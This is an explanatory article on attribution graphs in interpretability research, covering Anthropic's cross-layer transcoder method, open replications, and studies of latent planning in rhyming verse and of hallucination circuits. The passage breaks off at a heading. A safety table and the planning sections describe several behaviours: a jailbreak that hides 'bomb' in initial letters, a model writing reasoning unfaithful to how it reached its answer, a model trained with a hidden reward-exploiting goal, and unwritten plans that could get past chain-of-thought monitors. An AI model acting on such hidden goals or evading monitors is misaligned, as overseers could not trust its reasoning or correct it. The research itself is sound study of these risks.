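# What attribution graphs of production language models have shown about safety

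## What is an attribution graph, and which safety claims rest on one?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a single output token (a word or part of a word) on a single prompt. It shows which features inside the model influenced which others and, through them, the output. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a request for something harmful". Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its tests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 and at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

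Research on attribution graphs belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a neural network's internal steps in terms people can follow. This matters for safety because a model's answer does not show how the model produced it. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have combined several clues about the danger or reacted to one alarming word, and these two processes can lead to different behavior on the next request.

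A harmless prompt raises the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data. The output is the same either way, so telling which happened requires examining the model's internal computation.

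### Tokens, layers and features

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and an attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws from each earlier one. In the Dallas prompt, information computed at the word "Dallas" has to reach the final word "is", where the model predicts the next token. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a position, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

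Studying such a network by asking what each neuron responds to mostly fails because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often slightly active, which makes it hard to say when one is really firing.

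Researchers get around this by training a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in the vector. The best-known version, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the same activity it takes in, so it shows what a model represents at some point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Because it imitates the computation itself, researchers can trace how a feature in an early layer affects a feature in a later one.

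Features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active and the output tokens whose probability it raises or lowers the most. Several of the features active in the Dallas prompt respond to the English word "capital". Another also responds to a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province, which suggests that it represents the idea of a capital more than the English word.

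### The cross-layer transcoder

The simplest arrangement uses a separate transcoder for each MLP layer, called a per-layer transcoder. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

Write $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder turns it into feature activations $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$:

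$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the pattern that one feature looks for. JumpReLU is a function that gives zero when its input lies below a threshold and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, which is what keeps most features silent most of the time. The decoder then estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up the contributions of the features at that layer and at every earlier one:

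$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training leaves the original model alone and adjusts the CLT to make the sum of two losses small. The first measures how far the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ falls from the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

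The second penalizes activity, summed over the $N$ features of each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so strengthening a strongly active feature adds little to the penalty, which behaves roughly like a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how fast tanh levels off. The factor $\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors taken together. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. A higher value gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.

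Models often repeat and amplify the same signal over many layers, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten the graph by collapsing that repetition. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with the CLT. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may well perform the repetition that the CLT leaves out.

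### From a stand-in model to a graph

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by a trained CLT's estimate, while the attention layers run as usual. It is only a rough copy because small errors at one layer feed into the next. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts.

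The researchers therefore build a closer match to the original for a single prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and its normalization denominators, the numbers it uses to rescale its vectors between steps. They freeze both at the recorded values. Then, at every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the construction guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

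Freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. Once attention and normalization are fixed, the only nonlinear element left is each feature's own threshold, and what arrives at a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. That gives the edges of the graph an exact meaning. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times a linear weight. To get the weight, the method follows the source's output along every linear route to the target:

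$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target features, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions. The matrix $J$ describes how a signal travels from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weight is large and positive if the source writes in a direction that the target's encoder responds to. If the source writes in the opposite direction, the weight is negative and the source inhibits the target.

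Suppose, for illustration, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is then 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and nothing else contributes, the "Texas" feature receives an input of 2.5. It is active if its threshold is below 2.5. In a full graph, a feature's incoming edges always add up to its input, so all of its activity can be traced to its sources in the graph.

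An attribution graph leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. Besides features, it has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, nodes for the likeliest output tokens, and error nodes for what the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) failed to reproduce. An error node has edges going out but none coming in, and nobody can interpret it. The edges also don't explain attention. They show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the original papers, extends the method to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features.

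A raw graph is far too big to read. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning cuts this down. The algorithm takes the absolute size of each edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and collects them in a matrix $M$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

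$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs a manageable size.

Even so, hundreds of nodes often remain. In the last step, researchers manually merge features that play the same role into supernodes, using their own judgement of what the features mean. In the Dallas graph, one supernode contains features for various things related to Texas. Another, "say a capital", contains features that push the model towards naming a capital city. The "say Austin" supernode includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas, because the output token it promotes most is "Austin",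 and that is the part of its behaviour that matters for this prompt.

### What the Dallas graph shows

The finished diagram has two paths that merge. The "Dallas" features, with a smaller contribution from "state", activate the "Texas" features. The "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".

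The graph also has an edge that runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas", as one would expect from a memorized association between the two cities. So for this prompt, the model reasons in two steps and takes the shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

All of this describes the local replacement model. To test whether it also holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers intervened on the original model. In each intervention, they suppressed, boosted or swapped a group of features over a chosen range of layers, let the later layers run, and measured the effects on other features and on the output. They settled the labels and the supernodes before measuring these effects.

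In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the undisturbed model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers set the "Dallas" features to minus two times their normal value, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became largely inactive, while "say a capital" changed little. The model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals.

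Suppressing a group of features shows that the group matters, but it is weaker evidence of what the group represents, since damaging almost any important part of a network will change its output. Swapping features is a better test. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that had the same role as "Texas", which were features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California". The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

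Injecting features for other places also made the model answer with their capitals, giving Atlanta for Georgia, Victoria for British Columbia, Beijing for China, and Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire. The last three required injections at eight times the features' strength, compared with twice for California and Georgia. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally into the circuit. Still, this pattern is hard to explain by a purely memorized link from Dallas to Austin. Some later step in the model evidently takes whatever place is represented at that point and supplies its capital.

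When researchers intervene on a CLT, some effects on intermediate features follow automatically from how they apply the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to effects on the model's output, as in the Sacramento case.

### The models behind the graphs, and the open tools

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes and used the largest, with 30 million features, for most of the case studies. Anthropic trained this CLT on about 16 billion tokens, and on average 235 of its features are active on a given token. The second model was an 18-layer transformer that Anthropic uses for research, with CLTs of up to 10 million features. It has been pretrained to predict text but not finetuned to act as an assistant, so it is useful for testing the method but of little use for studying refusals. One case study, on a hidden goal, used a specially finetuned variant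 of Haiku with its own 10-million-feature CLT.

Outsiders cannot rerun these experiments because Anthropic has not published the models' weights, but they can apply the same method to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced an open library, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had written as members of the company's fellowship programme. Decode Research built the library into its website Neuronpedia, where users can generate a graph from a prompt, label and group its nodes, and share the result without writing code. The first supported models were small ones, Google's Gemma-2-2B with two billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with one billion. By November 2025 Hanna and colleagues had reported tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the package page of *circuit-tracer* now lists versions of Gemma 3 with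 up to 27 billion.

Most of the transcoders on that list are per-layer, and one likely reason is the compute needed to train a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a standard data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take over 3,800. An open replication may therefore use a different type of transcoder from the original as well as a different model, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

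The Dallas result, at least, has been reproduced in another model. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph again showed "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, with shortcuts running directly from Dallas to Austin. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a second library for making such graphs. The interpretability company Goodfire built its own version and used it to study how GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the graphs as approximations of the underlying model's computation. When the joint review appeared, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on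 Neuronpedia, though Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concede that small models' behaviours are often less exciting than Haiku's.

The same review calls a graph an "execution trace". It records how the model handled one input, much as a log records one run of a program, and does not show the general rule. The Dallas graph shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how the model stores geography. A claim about that requires comparing many prompts.

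*CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs at larger scale, and Neuronpedia has added graphs that also trace attention. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to label features in Gemma-2-2B, based on five passages on which each feature is active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.

### The safety claims

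Six of the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues bear on safety, and they use the same kind of argument as the example about the capital of Texas. A graph suggests a path through the model, and interventions on the original model test parts of it. The table gives the central claim of each case study. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and a reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training.

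| Subject | What the researchers studied | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A rhyming couplet | Features for possible rhyme words are active before the line begins and shape its wording. |
| Hallucination | Questions about familiar and unfamiliar names | "Can't answer" features are active by default; features for familiar names suppress them, sometimes wrongly. |
| Refusal | A request for an advert for cleaning with bleach and ammonia | Finetuning joined features for particular harms into general "harmful request" features. |
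| Jailbreak | A prompt that hides the word "bomb" in initial letters | The model spells out the word without first recognizing the request, and grammar then favours finishing the sentence over refusing. |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A hard calculation with an answer suggested by the user | The model works backwards from the suggested answer while its written steps look like a real calculation. |
| Hidden goal | A variant of Haiku trained to exploit flaws in reward models | Features for those flaws are part of how the model represents its assistant character, and they drive the behaviour. |

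## Does a language model plan ahead when it writes?

Safety researchers often check on a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They have caught models scheming this way, or working towards a secret goal, in tests designed to provoke it. But a model that could settle on a goal internally and choose its words to reach it, without writing the plan down, might get past a monitor that checks only the text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this ability latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and give undetected scheming as a reason to measure it.

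Language models produce one token at a time, so a model could in principle write a fluent page without choosing any word in advance. Rhyming verse is a good test of whether models plan, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before, and the words leading up to it still have to make sense.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have picked a likely ending first and written towards it. The researchers expected it to improvise.

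The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested planning. Important parts of the graph were at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

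To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They intervened at one token position at a time and measured how the probabilities for the final word changed. Only the intervention on the newline had any effect. This is unsurprising for the suppression, since the planned-word features were active only on the newline. The injection of "green" is more informative because it could have worked at other positions but did not.

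The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model changed the wording to fit the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change in wording matters more than the change of rhyme, because we would not expect the middle of the line to change if the model had only stored a rhyme for later use.

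Lindsey and colleagues then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features as the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but reads naturally. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the scoring was loose or the feature represents the animal more than the word.

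The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a planned word that researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how often the model plans a word on its own. The evidence on that is weaker, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have missed some of the features, or that the model may not always plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, drawn from a sample biased by the limits of their tools.

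### What counts as planning

Several earlier studies claimed evidence of planning because a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could predict the model's later words. Hanna and Ameisen consider this evidence too weak. A model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could easily predict its later output. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

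The researchers demonstrated the problem by having models continue short stories with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well for some models, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of around 0.6. But when the researchers replaced all of the model's activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal in less than 10% of cases.

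Their own definition has two conditions, both of which require a causal effect. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and internally represents some token or concept $t$.

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output $t$ at a later position $n + k$, with $k > 1$.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits $t$.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. The rabbit couplet meets both conditions, since the "rabbit" features affected the final word and the earlier word "like".

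### Small plans in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same two things in five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, not CLTs. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent check.

The simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". Of 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 required "an". All five models handled "a" well. The two smallest always chose "a", accuracy on "an" rose with size among the mid-sized models, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

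The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features that promote the right article. Setting the planned-word features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Boosting them to five times their normal strength on examples that a model had got wrong improved its choices considerably, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random features did not. Both zeroing and boosting the planned-word features had almost no effect on choosing "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

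The "accountant" feature promotes the token "an" largely through other features that select the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed, most of its effect on "an" disappeared. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit instead of planning. That is harder to believe of "there is 1 dog left", where the models also picked the verb to fit a number they had not yet written.

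On that second task, the small models wrongly wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion or more parameters performed perfectly. The models did worse on a Spanish version, with "el" and "la". No model chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and intervening on the few planning features that could be found made little difference.

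### Couplets in Qwen-3

Rhyming requires planning further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models did much less planning on this task. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had each model write a second line for each. The largest model in the circuit study rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

Its graphs show that the model improvises more than Haiku does. There is little sign of a plan when the model begins the second line. Features for "near the end of a line" later become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. Those features activate similar ones in the second line, which eventually produce a rhyme.

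Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fairly high rate, given that they rhyme only about 60% of the time without this steering, so there was forward planning of a kind. To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under steering and asked the steered model to finish them. It was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from these lines than from the lines it had originally written, so the steering had changed the wording, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

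A few graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase around the word. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

### Jacopin's stress test

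The couplet results from Qwen-3 don't settle whether Haiku's newline result would appear in other models under the same kind of intervention. Jacopin (2026) tested this in *Planning or Improvisation?*, using open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main experiment covers seven model-transcoder pairs, some repeated with a different rhyme.

Jacopin splits the Haiku result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. Only the last two are evidence of planning, because in a model that improvises, the intervention would also work at only one position, the one just before the rhyme.

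As claimed, the intervention worked at a single position in all seven pairings. That position was the final token of the prompt in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. In a larger set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, which always peaked at the final token. Intervening at the newline had no effect. The intervention was strong enough to change what the model would write in only two of the seven pairings, where the injected word reached probabilities of 48% and 85%. In the other five, the word's probability stayed below 1%.

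Random features also had most of their effect at the final token, though that effect was far weaker. So the location of the peak mostly reflects how transformers work, since anything added right before the output can affect it directly.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, so the models had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment that was closer to the original. The prompt now ended at the newline, where Jacopin intervened, and the model wrote the whole last line. Across 8,640 lines, the injection affected the next word but not the rhyme. When Jacopin suppressed the old rhyme and injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", but the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about". In Haiku, by contrast, an injection on the newline did affect the end of the line.

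Jacopin's choice of features may still have been flawed. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a finished rhyme to what had caused it. Jacopin had no tool for making attribution graphs with these transcoders on a consumer graphics card, and instead searched for features whose output promotes rhyming words. This search favours features that make the model output a word immediately and could miss features that hold a word for later.

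The last experiment avoids this problem because it uses no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin then copied the model's entire internal state on the newline, at every layer, from one poem into the other. If the newline carried the plan, the next line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. It switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. The two newline states did differ, so some information about the rhyme word had reached the newline, but the model did not measurably use it for the rhyme.

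This last test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B did not rhyme reliably enough on poems of this form. It is still the strongest evidence in the study, because it does not depend on a choice of features or steering strength.

Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation. None of the experiments tested Haiku, so they cannot show that the original result is wrong. By Jacopin's estimate, Haiku is roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and planning at the newline may appear only above 2.6 billion parameters. A plan might also take a form that the transcoders cannot show, although the copying experiment makes this less likely for Gemma 2 2B. The simplest reading is that these small models improvise. An earlier version of the paper stated this as a finding, but Jacopin withdrew the claim after reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does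 not prove there is none.

### Does the newline matter in larger models?

If size alone were the explanation, larger open models should behave more like Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state on the newline. They compared these with probes on the first token of the new line to see how much information was specific to the newline. The newline probes' advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

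That looks like planning emerging with scale, but Ma and Rui also tested whether the models used the information, using the same kind of copying as Jacopin. They ran one poem whose first line ended in "fright" and another whose first line ended in "fear", copied the model's state at one position from the second into the first, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui copied every layer at once.

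| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B depends heavily on the newline. In its early layers, the rhyme can be changed at the last word of the first line, and from around layer 30 it can be changed at the newline instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads (units within an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern). Copying only the rhyme information that those five heads carried to the newline changed the rhyme in 57% of the lines. The estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is far too wide for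 this uncertainty to matter.

A probe can detect the rhyme at the newline in the larger Qwen and Llama models, but the models hardly use that information. A study that relied on probes alone would have reported a planning site in all three families.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar map by a different route and with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with a vector added at a single token. To turn a rhyme with "pain" into one with "sick", they took the average activity $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ over many lines with each ending and computed

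$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{sick}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{pain}}\right)$$

Adding this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, because a 9-billion-parameter Gemma shows this newline effect and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Nobody has yet shown why these two Gemma models differ from the others.

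Even in Gemma3 27B, the newline is less essential than it seemed to be in Haiku. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma from attending to the newline, it still rhymed and planned well, and the same was true when they blocked only the last word. It failed when they blocked both. The rhyme information is evidently in both places, and the model can use either.

### A disagreement about small models

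Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. This fits poorly with the results of Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

The conflict seems to come largely from how the two teams test for backward planning. Maar and colleagues delete the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. If the model produces the original rhyme more often than chance, the wording of the second line must have favoured it. All 23 models showed this effect, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering while the model fills in the word. The model is then under strong pressure to rhyme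 whatever the second line contains, so a slight effect of its wording could easily go unnoticed. Both results could be right if small models let a rhyme influence their wording but do not build the line around it.

Their question-answering results are easier to reconcile. When Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, for instance from "eye" to "heart", all 23 models shifted between "an" and "a" to match. Hanna and Ameisen had also found that boosting planning features helped mid-sized models choose the right article.

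The two teams also agree that planning for a specific word is rare in open models. Maar and colleagues used steering to try to make a couplet end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. This changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering could have on whole families of rhymes. Haiku differs because its "rabbit" features represent a particular word that fits the rhyme, chosen before the line began. A model that represents only the rhyme sound is keeping track of a requirement already set by the prompt.

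### From rhymes to scheming

There is good evidence that Haiku can plan the ending of a line of poetry before writing the line. In the rabbit couplet, features for a specific word were active before the line began, and changing them changed both the ending and the words that led to it. The 25-poem test shows that the model can use an injected word in the same way in many other poems. How often it plans without an injected word is unknown, and outsiders cannot check.

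There is strong evidence that open models make one-word plans, and that information at the end of one line controls the rhyme of the next. Researchers have not found open models planning a whole line towards a chosen word, as Haiku does. There is also no sign of a general planning mechanism that a model applies to every task. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and couplets, and in Gemma2 9B the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. They suspect that models learn to plan task by task, where planning helps them predict text and they have spare capacity.

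Scheming would require much more than planning a rhyme. A rhyme plan lasts for one line, usually fewer than ten words. It serves a goal the user asked for, and the result is visible as soon as the line is written. A scheming model would have to keep a goal of its own over a long task, hide it from the people overseeing it, and choose actions that serve it. None of these experiments tested for any of that. The rabbit couplet does show that a model can hold an aim it has not written down and choose words to fit it. Haiku also worked backwards from an answer a user had suggested, which is closer to a safety problem.

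Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 but think the trend with model size is worth monitoring. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, may increase the pressure to plan. In ordinary pretraining, the model is given the correct previous words at every step, so a badly chosen "a" is penalized only slightly. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training pushes it harder to avoid them.

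Finding a longer plan with an attribution graph would be harder than finding "rabbit". In that case the researchers knew which word to trace back from, but a hidden goal might influence a thousand words without determining any one of them. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a broader pattern of activity, such as the one behind a decision to refuse or to make a certain suggestion. This is possible in principle but requires identifying the pattern first, and they note that there has been little work on this.

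## Why does a model sometimes answer when it does not know?

A language model hallucinates when it presents made-up information as fact. Pretraining encourages this, because a model learning to predict text does better by guessing plausibly than by saying it does not know. Lindsey and colleagues invented the name Michael Batkin and gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. But when a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, Haiku apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

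Finetuning had evidently added a mechanism that stops the model from guessing when it acts as an assistant. The researchers used attribution graphs to look for this mechanism and then find out why it sometimes fails.

### Declining by default

The graph for the first token of Haiku's apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards apologizing. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or writes that it has too little information.

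Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant feed directly into the "can't answer" features. This suggests that Haiku declines every question by default unless something else prevents it. A group of "unknown name" features also strengthens the "can't answer" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this group, so it also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

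To find out what turns the default off, the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Graphs leave out inactive features, so a graph for "Basketball" could not directly explain why Haiku did not apologize. The researchers instead examined what influenced the "can't answer" features, which were weak or inactive on this prompt. Features for Michael Jordan activated groups of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

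On this account, Haiku declines to answer about Michael Batkin because nothing about the name suppresses the default refusal. It doesn't need to detect that it lacks information about him.

### Interventions, and two results that did not fit

If the account is right, boosting the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt should make Haiku answer. It did, with a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The randomness suggests that these features let the model answer but don't contain the answer. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The model may have expressed doubt in this odd form because the prompt asked for a single word.

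Most of the other interventions also matched the graphs, but activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline. Those features promote "can't answer" in the graph for Batkin, so we would expect at least some tendency to apologize. Perhaps the features for Jordan suppressed the refusal too strongly, or perhaps "unknown name" matters less than it appears to in the graph.

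The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Interventions this strong may also change the output through routes that the model does not normally use.

### The paper Karpathy did not write

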